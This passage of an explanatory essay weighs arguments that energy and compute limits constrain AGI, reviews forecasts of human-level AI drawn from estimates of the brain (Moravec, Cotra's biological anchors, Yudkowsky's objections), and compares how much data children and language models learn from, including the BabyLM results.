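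The premise can also fail in the other direction. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* treats the brain's computation as an upper bound on what a machine of human ability needs. That is reasonable for the best possible software, since the brain already manages with that much. Inefficient software can need more, and today's models may be inefficient.

Part of the premise is a definition. Stiefel and Coggan rule out "shortcuts" in advance because, in their view, clever algorithms are not robust, flexible or adaptable and so are not truly intelligent. By that definition, no efficient program's success could count as evidence against their argument. Yet they also conclude that an AI takeover is highly unlikely, and a takeover would depend on what a system can do, whether or not it meets their definition of intelligence.

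### Must a superintelligence beat everyone at once?

The larger of their two results also requires *G* to be 8 billion. They reason that people achieve things together, so a superintelligence should have to outdo the whole species. But they take *s* = 3 from comparing one human with one chimpanzee, and nobody thinks a person must outperform all the world's chimpanzees combined to count as more intelligent than a chimpanzee. The same comparison suggests that a modest increase in energy can produce a large gain in intelligence, because everything that separates human thought from a chimpanzee's came with a brain only about three times as large.

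Multiplying by the population also treats humanity as one mind working on one problem. People think mostly about their own lives, and much of that thinking is the same from one person to the next. Stiefel and Coggan say that a group's output does not grow in proportion to its size, but they still use the full 8 billion.

Power use matters more when many copies of an AI run at once. *Counting AGIs* quotes a 2022 claim by the writer Holden Karnofsky that the computing power used to create the first human-level system could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each. At *f* = 100, each copy would draw 1,200 watts, so 300 million of them would take 360 gigawatts, or 30% of US generating capacity. A one-gigawatt power station could run about 830,000. Electricity could therefore limit the number of copies long before it prevented anyone from running one.

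### Dettmers on stalled chips

Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, makes a more recent version of the argument in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025). He argues that AI is running out of affordable computation, a claim that doesn't rely on a gap between brains and machines. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can do everything people can, which for Dettmers includes physical work.

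Dettmers starts with the limits on moving data. A chip can only compute with numbers that have reached its arithmetic circuits. Memory right beside those circuits is fast but small, and a larger memory takes up more room, so its signals have further to travel. Smaller transistors improve the efficiency of arithmetic faster than the efficiency of moving data. Ororbia and Friston (2023) say in *Mortal Computation* that moving data between a processor and off-chip memory takes nearly 100 times as much power as the arithmetic done on it. Dettmers says a designer could fit far more arithmetic circuits onto a chip, but the memory could not supply them with data fast enough.

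He thinks graphics chips, the kind used to train AI, reached their best performance for the money around 2018. Since then, manufacturers have added improvements that work only once, such as faster memory and the move from 16-bit numbers to 8-bit and then 4-bit. Each further step in AI performance takes exponentially more computation. Exponential improvements in chips used to offset this, so costs rose slowly. He argues that costs must now rise exponentially, and he gives scaling "maybe one, maybe two more years" before it becomes physically infeasible.

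This is a better argument than the ones built on the brain's 20 watts, because a ceiling depends on how fast energy use grows with performance. Its short deadline is harder to defend on physical grounds. Grok 4's final training run used as much energy as a steady draw of 35 megawatts for a year. If chips never improved again, a run 100 times as large would take 3.5 gigawatts for a year, and one 1,000 times as large would take 35 gigawatts, about 3% of US generating capacity. The larger run would also occupy about 28 million H100s for the year. It would be physically possible, though investors might well refuse to pay for it.

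Dettmers also compares computing to biology. He says human brains cannot grow any larger because a pregnant woman could not digest enough food to support a bigger brain in both herself and her baby, and he thinks digital computing is close to a similar limit. The comparison is weak because a data centre can draw on as many power stations as its owner can connect to it.

Dettmers has predicted imminent limits before. As a doctoral student, he wrote that silicon could never match the brain's density of computation at 20 watts, because a chip packed that tightly would overheat and be impossible to manufacture. In another early comment, quoted in *Comments on The Singularity Is Nowhere Near*, he predicted that computing would reach its physical boundaries "within a couple of years", with perhaps two more orders of magnitude of capability to come.

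Dan Fu, who leads work at Together AI on the low-level programs that run on AI chips, replied within a week. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his argument that leading training runs often use only about 20% of their chips' arithmetic capacity, and that running a model often uses less than 10%. He also argues that existing models lag behind the hardware, because developers trained them on older chips and the largest clusters of new chips had yet to produce any models. Using the chips' full capacity would increase the arithmetic done in training by a factor of five at most, and in running models by more than ten. Some of that gain is probably out of reach, because utilisation is low partly for the reason Dettmers complains about, which is that chips have to wait for data. Fu's reply therefore postpones the limit by a step or so, and the gain he describes is also one that can be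 made only once.

A year later, Dettmers's forecast is only partly tested, since his two years run until December 2027. The B300's fourfold gain over the H100 depends on its lowest precision, and lower precision is one of the improvements he expects to run out. The biggest challenge to his forecast is that, by Anthropic's account, most of its 2026 Claude models took no more than a fifth of the computation used to train Grok 4. Developers can evidently keep producing new models without ever larger training runs, so an end to scaling would not by itself stop progress. Dettmers allows for this when he says that better research and software could overtake scale.

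Dettmers also doesn't think that a limit on scaling makes AI weak. In January 2026 he wrote that agents should produce more than 90% of all code and text. When he debated Fu that month on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), the two agreed that agents were already very useful if people managed them well. Much of their remaining disagreement is about the word AGI. Dettmers expects robots to have limited effects, but his reason is that data about the physical world costs so much to collect, not that energy is limited.

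### Is digital computing wasteful by nature?

Some writers think the energy gap comes from something deeper than immature engineering. *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025) compares the megawatts used to train a language model with the brain's 20 watts, and interprets the 10⁵-fold gap as a sign of "fundamental architectural limitations" in digital AI. But this compares training a model with running a brain, and even a fair comparison would show only that the architecture is inefficient, not that it can't do the same tasks.

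In *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence*, the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta (2026) explains where the waste might come from. Digital computing is medium-independent, which means that the same program can run on any material that can hold its ones and zeros. She argues that this independence requires extra energy. Suppose someone sends signals with a forearm. If only "up" and "down" count, each position carries one bit. If a viewer can tell 16 angles apart, each position carries four bits, but the code is easier to misread, and nobody could transfer it to a lamp that only switches on and off.

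In her view, evolution had to favor energy-efficient brains because neurons use a lot of energy and food was scarce. Brains therefore came to use every useful property of living cells, including a lot of chemistry that artificial neural networks leave out. She calls a system practically medium-independent if some formal description accounts for everything it is known to do and engineers could feasibly implement that description in a fundamentally different material. She doubts that any description of the brain meets both conditions, because a simple one would leave out some of the brain's abilities and one that included the chemistry would take too much energy to run on digital chips.

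The main uncertainty is how much of the chemistry matters to thinking. Chirimuuta calls this an open question in neuroscience and cites a 2018 study in which a very simplified model of visual cortex did surprisingly well compared with a more detailed one. Her evolutionary argument makes it likely that brains use their chemistry for something, but it doesn't show that a machine would need the same chemistry, or an energy-intensive imitation of it, to get the same results.

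Medium independence also lets developers copy a trained program to other machines. Ororbia and Friston call ordinary software "immortal" because it can move to new hardware when the old hardware fails. They recommend "mortal" computation, which ties a program to one physical device and saves energy by processing data where it is stored. When the device fails, everything it has learned is lost, as when a brain dies. A developer who gave up copying would have to train every machine separately and could no longer spread the cost of training over many copies. That saving may be worth far more than the electricity that digital computing wastes.

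If Chirimuuta is right, running a faithful copy of a human mind on digital chips will always take an impractical amount of energy. Her conclusion concerns "human-like" AGI, meaning a system that has the full set of human capacities, including consciousness and understanding, because it approximates the brain's own algorithms. She expressly leaves open that neural networks may have, or may come to have, an "alien form" of intelligence. Extending her argument to a limit on performance would require showing that no alien method can match human results within the available power. It would also require an estimate of how much energy digital computing wastes, which she leaves to future work. Digital computing could be inherently less efficient than a brain by a factor of 100 or of 10¹³, and only the larger factor would make a machine of human ability need more power than a national grid could supply.

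## Dating human-level AI from estimates of the brain

Krauss used the efficiency gap to estimate a delay by asking when a computer could match the brain while using no more power. Other forecasters have required only affordable computing power that matches the brain's, however much electricity it uses, and their dates are much earlier.

### Von Neumann's comparison of parts

The mathematician John von Neumann made an early comparison of single neurons with single vacuum tubes and transistors in *The Computer and the Brain* (1958). The book is the manuscript for lectures he had agreed to give at Yale in spring 1956, according to MacTutor's *Von Neumann Silliman lectures*.

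He estimated that the brain used 10 watts and had 10¹⁰ neurons, or 10⁻⁹ watts per neuron. A transistor used about a tenth of a watt, which is 10⁸ times as much. Neurons were also smaller by a similar factor. But a neuron needed about a hundredth of a second to fire and recover, and electronic parts were 10⁴ to 10⁵ times faster. He divided the neurons' advantage in power or volume by the electronic parts' advantage in speed, and concluded that neurons performed about 10,000 times as many actions as artificial parts of the same total volume or power.

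He applied this factor to questions of design, not to predict a date or a limit for machines. He concluded that small, slow parts favour working in parallel and bulky, fast ones favour working in sequence, so he expected large computers to work mostly in sequence. He also warned that the factor of 10,000 did not fully measure efficiency. Some steps need the results of earlier ones and cannot run in parallel, and a machine that does parallel work in sequence needs extra memory for the intermediate results.

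By his measure, chips are now more energy-efficient than neurons. His figures imply that a neuron performs 10¹¹ actions per joule, while an H100 performs 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP per joule at its rated speed. If each signal at a synapse counts as an action, the brain is still more efficient. His expectation about design did not hold for AI, which runs on chips that do thousands of operations at once.

### Moravec's retina

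In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec estimated that the brain performs 10¹³ operations per second. He predicted that supercomputers would reach that speed by about 2010 and that human-level AI would arrive at the same time. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021) recounts this prediction in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI did not arrive with them.

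Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, gave a higher estimate and explained how he scaled it up from the retina. The retina reports edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each such detection, so:

*1 million points × 10 images per second × 100 instructions = 10⁹ instructions per second*

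The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so an estimate of 10⁹ instructions per second for the retina implies 10¹⁴ for the brain. Both the retina estimate and the scaling are doubtful. Carlsmith, in a study for Open Philanthropy, points out that the retina also anticipates motion, adapts to changes in light and signals when something expected fails to appear. The scaling factor could be anywhere from 10³ to 10⁶, depending on whether one compares volume, neurons, synapses or energy.

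Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did the equivalent of 3 × 10¹² instructions per second, a thirtieth of that estimate. Moravec thought Kasparov could plausibly apply about the same fraction of his brainpower to chess, but he had no independent evidence for this. Chess may also need far less computation than either player used. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano as saying that a brain much smaller than an insect's is enough to play chess far better than people.

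The largest supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of 100 of the 10¹⁴ instructions per second that Moravec estimated would match the brain, but he doubted that anyone would dedicate a $20 million machine to imitating one person. He therefore extrapolated to when that much computing power would cost about $1,000, and predicted the 2020s. He expected abilities to follow as the hardware became cheap, because AI programs had run on roughly the same computing power from 1960 to 1990 and had improved quickly once it began to grow. He expected the hardest skills, such as movement and social interaction, to take until about 2048.

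His hardware date was close. Carlsmith reports that in 2020 a chip costing about $10,000 performed up to 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, although a FLOP is not quite the same unit as an instruction. *Thoughts on hardware* gives a 75% chance that a single high-end 2023 gaming PC could run a human-level AI at human speed, if someone knew how to build and train it.

Moravec also foresaw that developers would train programs on large computers and copy the results into cheaper machines. He suggested that the training computers might be 1,000 times as powerful as those in the robots, which implies 10¹⁷ operations per second. At that speed, Grok 4's training would have taken about 160 years. In Hanson and Moravec (1998), an exchange about the forecast, the economist Robin Hanson asked whether progress depended on the power of the typical researcher's computer. If so, he said, giving supercomputers to a few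 researchers and firing the rest could speed it up. AI companies have since concentrated computing power among relatively few researchers.

### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, forecast when "transformative" AI would arrive by estimating how much computation it would take to train such a system, then finding the year in which a developer could afford that computation. In AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she defined transformative AI as software that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25.

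Ajeya Cotra started from Carlsmith's work on how much computation the brain performs per second. But a brain also has to learn, and its design had to evolve. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains how she turned this into six possible estimates, or anchors, of the computation needed to train human-level AI.

The lifetime anchor is the computation a brain performs while growing up. Thirty-two years is about 10⁹ seconds, so at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second the total is 10²⁴ FLOP. Engineers' products are usually less efficient than nature's, and Cotra's median for this anchor was higher, at about 10²⁸ FLOP, according to the French AI safety centre CeSIA. She gave the anchor a weight of only 5%.

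The evolution anchor is the total computation done by every nervous system since the first neurons, about 10⁴¹ FLOP. Nearly all of it took place in nematodes, which are tiny worms.

Three neural network anchors combine the brain's processing power with scaling laws. They assume a network of roughly the brain's size and use the laws to estimate how many attempts at a task it needs to learn from:

*training FLOP = FLOP per second to run the network × seconds per attempt × number of attempts*

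The three differ in how long each attempt lasts, meaning how long the system must act before getting feedback on its performance. If the network runs at 10¹⁶ FLOP per second and needs 10¹³ attempts, training takes 10²⁹ FLOP when each attempt lasts a second and about 3 × 10³⁶ FLOP when each lasts a year. The sixth anchor uses the size of the human genome to estimate how many parameters the system needs.

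Cotra took a weighted average of the anchors and kept 10% of the weight for the possibility that all of them were too low. She then projected how fast computation would get cheaper and how much more developers would spend on it. She also assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years.

She estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, as Scott Alexander reports in *Biological Anchors* (2022). The median depends heavily on her assumptions. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists it as 2040 under her aggressive assumptions and 2090 under her conservative ones.

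Cotra revised her forecast in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), giving a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, with a median of about 2040. AI had progressed faster than she expected, and she now thought that training on short tasks might be enough. She had also adopted a less demanding definition of "transformative".

### Yudkowsky's objection and the reply

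Yudkowsky rejected the whole method of predicting when human-level AI will arrive from estimates of the brain's computation. He pointed out that a brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody would predict human-level AI for the year in which engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. That prediction is obviously absurd because we know that chips and neurons use energy in very different ways. He argued that they use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computation seems more reasonable only because we know less about how they use it.

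In his view, the arrival date depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind requires at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph only the first. Knowledge tends to accumulate, so he expected any estimate based on the methods of its day to be too high.

He also tested Cotra's allowance for algorithmic progress against history. If the computation needed for a task halves every two to three years, the methods of 2006 should have been able to match any AI result of 2021 by using about fifty times as much computing power. He found this hard to believe because researchers in 2006 were only starting to find ways to train networks with many layers. Some new methods make a task possible for the first time, and a steady reduction in the computation needed does not capture this.

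Karnofsky, who then helped to lead Open Philanthropy, replied in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (2021). He agreed that developers would almost certainly not build AI the way Cotra's model assumed, but argued that by the time they could afford that brute-force method, they would probably have found either a way to make it work or something cheaper. He put the chance of transformative AI at no less than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and two-thirds by 2100.

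In his *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), Karnofsky also answered the comparison with 20 watts. He said he would take a forecast based on power use seriously if AI had improved steadily as its useful power rose, and had shown insect-like abilities at about the power an insect uses. He thought computation came closer than power use to meeting such conditions.

This reply keeps the anchors relevant as an upper bound, but the bound is uncertain. It holds only if the brute-force method can work at all, and Karnofsky accepted that developers might lack the right training data. Even the evolution anchor may be too low to serve as an upper bound. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* points out that repeating evolution would require computation to simulate the animals' surroundings as well as their brains.

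An upper bound also doesn't rule out human-level AI arriving sooner. Cotra offered more than an upper bound when she called her probabilities "a rough central estimate" and gave only 10% to the years before 2031. Yudkowsky's objection is much stronger against that use of the anchors.

### The forecasts in late 2026

The world economy does not double every two and a half years, so Cotra's event has not happened. But AI has advanced much faster than her central forecast implied. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) describes AI systems completing very large software projects when the results are easy to check. Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) reports that most current forecasts of AGI fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s.

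If those forecasts are right, Cotra's original median was one or two decades too late. Alexander traces most of the error to algorithmic progress. Cotra expected it to improve efficiency by about 30% a year, but it actually tripled efficiency each year. Combined with growth in computing power, total progress was 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. Alexander cites John Crox, who put the measured rates into Tom Davidson's later version of the model and got 2030.

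By the same rates, the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP used to train Grok 4 in 2025 was equivalent to about 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 methods. That is more than the lifetime anchor, but AI has not yet transformed the economy. Either the anchor was too low, or the economic effects lag well behind training.

*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) disputes the claim that Cotra made only one large mistake. Alexander had argued that her extreme anchors cancel out. The reply compares this to trusting an economist's central forecast when the extremes allow for the return of Christ and the arrival of helpful aliens. It also points out that each earlier GPT generation took about 100 times as much training computation as the last, while GPT-5 probably took less than about ten times as much as GPT-4. Much of the improvement came from letting AI systems compute for longer while answering, which Cotra's model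 did not measure. This is a real gap in her model, though the extra computation can quickly become expensive.

Yudkowsky was right that 2050 was too late, and in 2021 he already doubted that refining the anchors could improve forecasts. But he expected the design behind GPT-3 to stop improving at about the level of GPT-4, and thought a different approach would probably have to replace it. Developers have gone far beyond that level with neural networks derived from the same design.

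Moravec's 1998 forecast may prove the most accurate on timing. He correctly predicted that AI would improve as researchers got more computing power, and when brain-scale hardware would become cheap. But the most capable systems required training runs far larger than he had allowed for and did not come from $1,000 machines, so his date was partly lucky.

### How much the brain estimate matters

The table converts different ranges and distances into years at the two growth rates. Unlike Cotra's model, it holds growth constant, so it shows how sensitive such forecasts are but does not reproduce her dates.

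| Range or distance | Orders of magnitude | Years at 3.6-fold growth | Years at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's main range for the brain, 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Training needs judged from brains or from language models | 7 | 13 | 7 |
| GPT-3's training to a target of 10³⁵ FLOP | 12 | 22 | 12 |
| Lifetime anchor to evolution anchor | 13 | 23 | 13 |

Changing the growth rate moves the date for 10³⁵ FLOP by ten years, while going from one end of Carlsmith's range to the other moves a date by at most seven. Better neuroscience would therefore have improved Cotra's forecast less than a better estimate of algorithmic progress would have.

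The brain is more useful for estimating how much computation it takes to run a human-level AI than to train one. Given good enough software, running one would take no more computation than the brain uses. The brain also shows that a system can learn in a few decades at that rate of computation, but no one knows how to reproduce the way it learns. *Thoughts on hardware* finds that the ratio of training computation to running computation is about seven orders of magnitude lower for brains than for projections from today's language models. Its author has no good explanation for the difference.

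## How much data people and AI systems learn from

Leading open language models learn from at least 100,000 times as many words as a child hears by age 13, but a child's eyes may take in more bytes of data than the models' training text contains.

### Words and tokens

The usual figure for a child, 100 million words, is on the high side. According to an essay on the forum LessWrong, a 2017 study estimated that children under four hear a few million words a year from adults, which would make tens of millions by age 12. In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (2023), the psychologist Michael Frank puts the range at 100,000 to a million words a month, which comes to 6 million to 60 million by age five. Someone who also reads two or three books a week could reach 400 million by age 20.

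Some developers publish how much text they train on. The LessWrong essay lists 14.8 trillion tokens for DeepSeek-V3, 15 trillion for Llama 3.1, 36 trillion for Qwen 3 and 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout. At three quarters of a word per token, the ratios to a 13-year-old's 100 million words are:

*15 trillion × 0.75 ÷ 100 million ≈ 110,000*

*40 trillion × 0.75 ÷ 100 million = 300,000*

Patel estimates that a person takes in 200 million tokens by adulthood, which would mean AI systems learn from 75,000 to 200,000 times as many. Patel himself puts the gap at close to a millionfold, because he thinks the largest training sets contain hundreds of trillions of tokens.

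In 2023, Frank put the data gap between children and language models at three to five orders of magnitude. It has grown since then because developers use more text. Llama 4 Scout's training set is 80 times as large as the one Frank gives for GPT-3. Developers used more text because it was plentiful and made models better, not because models had become 80 times worse at learning. The word ratio therefore measures how much text developers chose to use, not how much a model needs to match a child.

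### Sight and the other senses

Children also learn from what they see, hear and touch. The AI researcher Yann LeCun calculated in 2024 how much data reaches a four-year-old's brain through the eyes:

*2 million nerve fibres × 10 bytes per second × 16,000 waking hours ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes*

He compared this with a language model trained on 10¹³ tokens at two bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes. By that count, the child had taken in 57 times as much data as the model.

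The LessWrong essay corrects several of these numbers. A 2006 study recorded signals from guinea-pig retinas and estimated that a human retina sends the brain about 10 million bits per second. That is about 10 bits per fibre each second, whereas LeCun had assumed 80. The two eyes also see much the same scene, so the essay adds only 20% for the second one. At 12 million bits per second, a four-year-old has taken in about 86 trillion bytes, compared with 80 trillion in Llama 4 Scout's training text. LeCun's more recent figures are similar. According to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, he now estimates that all the text on the internet comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes and says a four-year-old has seen about the same amount.

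By age 12, the corrected total for a child's vision is 300 trillion bytes, nearly four times Scout's training text. The essay also compares information content. English text compresses to about one bit per character, which would shrink Scout's text to 20 trillion bytes and make the child's total 15 times as large. That ratio is probably too high, because the text is compressed much more thoroughly than the vision. The retina removes some repetition, but a child looks at the same rooms and faces for years.

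By Patel's count, in contrast, models learn from more data than people do. If a person takes in 100 billion tokens by adulthood, including sensory input, a model trained on 40 trillion tokens has had 400 times as much. The two estimates differ by a factor of more than 1,000 because there is no agreed way to convert what people see into tokens.

| What the comparison counts | Person | Model | Model ÷ person |
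|---|---|---|---|
| Words heard by a five-year-old in a quiet home | 6 million | 30 trillion | 5 million |
| Words heard by age 13 | 100 million | 30 trillion | 300,000 |
| Words heard and read by a bookish 20-year-old | 400 million | 30 trillion | 75,000 |
| Language and sensations by adulthood, in tokens | 100 billion | 40 trillion | 400 |
| Vision by age four against text, in bytes | 86 trillion | 80 trillion | 0.9 |
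| Vision by age 12 against text, in bytes | 300 trillion | 80 trillion | 0.3 |
| Vision by age 12 against compressed text, in bytes | 300 trillion | 20 trillion | 0.07 |

The intelligence of blind people is the best evidence that the volume of sensory data matters little. In a comment on the essay, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes estimates from memory that vision supplies more than 99% of the data that reaches the brain. But people born blind, and deafblind people, are about as intelligent as everyone else, so people don't seem to need all that visual data to become intelligent. Patel makes the same argument.

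Byrnes acknowledges that his percentage is uncertain. The essay's guess is that hearing, touch, balance and the sense of body position might together add as much data as vision, in which case a blind person would lose only half. That reply is weaker for people who are also deaf, though a deafblind child still handles objects, moves around and gets responses from other people. These cases are evidence against the idea that people need a huge amount of sensory data, but even a small amount of physical and social experience may teach a child a great deal that text does not.

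### What evolution can supply

Another possibility is that people start life already trained, with evolution as the training run. Whatever evolution learned has to pass through the genome, which has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities and so carries two bits:

*3 billion × 2 bits = 6 billion bits = 0.75 gigabytes*

Patel gives the size of the human genome as 3 gigabytes. The correct figure is about 750 megabytes, which strengthens his argument. The brain has roughly 150 trillion synapses, so even if the whole genome described the brain, it would hold only one bit for every 25,000 synapses, too little to list the strength of each connection. At 16 bits per parameter, the genome could store about 375 million parameters, while Patel puts leading models at around 5 trillion. People must therefore learn most of what they know during their lives.

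But the genome's 0.75 gigabytes is ample room for rules, and one rule can specify the wiring of billions of cells. *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (Aw, Kotar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two things that might be innate, the machinery of learning, such as its objectives and architecture, and content, such as concepts. The genome could easily hold the machinery and a little content, such as the basic grasp of objects, agents and events that some psychologists think infants are born with. The size of the genome limits how much knowledge people inherit, but even a small amount can save a learner a lot of data if it rules out most of the wrong answers in advance.

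Patel thinks evolution mainly found good settings for learning and good loss functions, and he credits the researcher Adam Marblestone with the view that the loss functions mattered more. A loss function scores a network's errors during training, and so determines what it learns. In people, inborn drives such as hunger, pain, curiosity and interest in other people might play a similar role. Rewards for curiosity helped AI programs master Atari games in which points are rare, which gives this idea some support. But nobody has measured how much such drives reduce the data a child needs, and according to the LessWrong essay, Byrnes doubts that they explain much of the gap.

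Patel also argues that evolution can explain only part of the gap. If a model's first trillions of tokens only make up for what evolution gave people, a trained model should learn its next skill about as easily as an educated adult does. Patel says it doesn't. As evidence, Patel notes that developers pay hundreds of experts per skill to write examples and marking schemes, and that a model may attempt each practice task hundreds or thousands of times.

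### A video game without familiar cues

Adults bring years of learning to any new task, in addition to what they inherit. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much this helps. They built a simple game in which a character must fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and monsters, then redrew it to hide one kind of cue at a time. The layout and rules stayed the same, and a new group of 120 people played each version.

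They also checked that the redrawn games were not simply harder to see, using an artificial agent that learned by trial and error from scratch, with a bonus for curiosity. The full game was too large for the agent, so it played a smaller one with similar changes.

| Change to the game | People's average time | Effect on the agent (smaller game) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 minutes | – |
| Plain blocks replace recognisable objects | 4.3 minutes | No significant change |
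| Textures hide where one can walk and climb | 4.7 minutes | No significant change |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 minutes | Not tested |
| Textures hide this, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 minutes | Nearly twice as slow |
| Decoy blocks hide where the objects are | 7.7 minutes | No significant change |
| All object cues hidden together | 20 minutes | Not tested |

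With every object cue hidden, people moved almost at random and died 40 times on average, up from about three. Many gave up, and the researchers had to raise the pay. Some said they could finish only by memorising the game. The agent slowed down when similar things stopped looking alike, probably because its type of neural network has a built-in preference for visual similarity. The other changes didn't slow it because it started with no other assumptions about the game.

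People finished the smaller game in about 3,000 key presses, while the agent needed about 4 million, roughly 1,300 times as many. When the researchers removed the meaningful pictures, people needed 6,500 presses and the agent still needed about 4 million, so the ratio fell to about 600. Removing all the cues from the full game increased people's time 11-fold. If their key presses on the smaller game rose by the same factor, the ratio would still be more than 100. Nobody ran that test, and even without the cues people would have known which way is down, what the arrow keys do and that games have goals. Prior knowledge clearly accounts for a large part of the gap on this game, but the experiment doesn't show whether it accounts for all of it.

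Prior knowledge can also mislead. In another small game, players saw a princess, assumed the goal was to reach her, and ended the game. An agent that moved at random found hidden rewards along the way and collected almost four times as much as the players did.

The same problem affects many well-known comparisons, such as the one between AI systems and a teenager who learns to drive in about 20 hours, after 16 years of moving around. A fairer test would give the AI system some background knowledge too.

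### Teaching people and language models the same facts

Han and McClelland (2025) ran such a test in *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don’t*. They invented a ranking of five famous Americans, including Einstein, Elvis Presley and Lincoln, by skill at chess. People and language models both learned it from eight true-or-false statements about neighbours in the ranking, repeated many times. Both had prior information about the five Americans but none about the ranking, because it was invented.

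The researchers taught the models in two ways. For fine-tuning, they adjusted the parameters of an already trained model using the new statements. For in-context learning, they put the statements and correct answers in the prompt. To pass 90% accuracy on this task, fine-tuned models needed 35 repetitions, people needed ten, and models that learned in context needed two. The fine-tuning figure depends on the settings the researchers chose.

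The difference was bigger on questions about what followed from the statements. People answered 86% to 90% of all the test questions correctly, and fine-tuned models 73% to 79%. The fine-tuned models could only guess when the names came in the opposite order. For example, after learning that Lincoln was better than Einstein, they could not tell whether Einstein was worse than Lincoln. Models did better with in-context learning, but still not as well as people. Many of the best human learners had worked out the whole ranking without being asked to. The models could use such a ranking if they were given one, but did not build it themselves.

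These results somewhat overstate how well people learn, because the researchers excluded the quarter of participants who had not learned the statements well enough. The three models tested, all open and with about 70 billion parameters each, are also well behind today's best. The experiment still distinguishes between using information in a prompt and storing it in a model's parameters, which the word ratio does not. A model can use new information in its prompt very quickly, and according to the LessWrong essay, leading models often pick up an unfamiliar notation from a single example. Storing the same information in the parameters, where it lasts after the conversation ends, takes more repetition and produces less flexible knowledge.

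But models acquired their ability to learn in context by training on trillions of tokens. To find out whether they need that much data, researchers have to train them from scratch on the amount a child gets.

### Starting from scratch on a child's data

A child's data may be enough to learn early vision. Aw and colleagues trained a network on 868 hours of video from cameras worn by 34 young children, about three months of waking life. The network was given one full frame and a tenth of another frame from a fraction of a second later, and it had to predict the rest of the second frame. To find an object's edges, the researchers then made a small patch of the object appear to move and checked what else the network predicted would move with it.

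With no training on specific tasks, the network correctly judged which of two points was farther away more than 90% of the time. It picked out objects about as well as several systems trained on labelled images, and was nearly perfect on most simple tests of how objects move when a hand pushes or lifts them. A version trained on 132 hours of video from one child did about as well on most tasks. An older method did much worse on the same video, so the learning method made a large difference. The researchers assumed that people would do almost perfectly on these tasks and did not test children. They also did not test whether the network treats hidden objects as still existing.

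Learning what words refer to may not need much data either. Scientific American reported in 2024 that a basic model learned to match words to images from 61 hours of one child's video and sound.

For language as a whole, the main test is the BabyLM contest, which began in 2023. Its two main tracks limit entrants to 100 million or 10 million words of training text. At first, entrants could train on the text as many times as they liked. The organisers have since limited the total number of words processed in training to ten times the size of the text, according to *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026).

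The standard grammar test, BLiMP, contains 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail. A model passes an item if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, report that the best BabyLM Challenge entry, GPT-BERT, scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Individual people score about 90%. Children reach adult-like grammar by about age five, after hearing some 50 million words. The model therefore came within a few points of people on this test after training on about twice as many words as a five-year-old has heard, or up to 20 times as many if repeated passes over the same text are counted. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, found that some entries did about as well on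 BLiMP as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Most of the trillions of tokens in modern training sets evidently do little to improve models' command of common grammar.

Progress has slowed, and no entry in the 2025 contest beat GPT-BERT in the 100-million-word track. On 6 May 2026, the best scores for that year's contest were 81% in English, 82% in Dutch and 79% in Chinese, according to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026). In October, *Qwenfant* (Edman and Fraser, 2026) reported first place in a new track for all three languages, 11 points above its baseline. Edman and Fraser improved their training text by having a large language model summarise and translate it. That model had learned from far more text than any child hears, so the gain does not come only from learning more from a child-sized amount of text.

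Models have more trouble with rarer grammar. To turn "The dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, a speaker has to move the second "is" to the front. Bazin and colleagues report that models trained on up to 100 million words did barely better than guessing on questions of this kind, and that more data within that range did not help. The 2025 entries also fell short of people on a set of language-understanding tasks.

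Researchers in the contests have also tried to imitate how children learn, with little success. Frank suggested that sensory experience and social interaction might explain part of children's advantage. But no entry trained on both images and text beat the organisers' own models, and none that learned by interacting with another model beat the best text-only entries, according to *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026). Bazin and colleagues also found no consistent benefit from training on speech addressed to children. These failures may be due to the methods more than the data. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) concludes that current architectures still struggle to combine vision with language learning, and Charpentier and colleagues acknowledge that the image data they supplied may have held entrants back.

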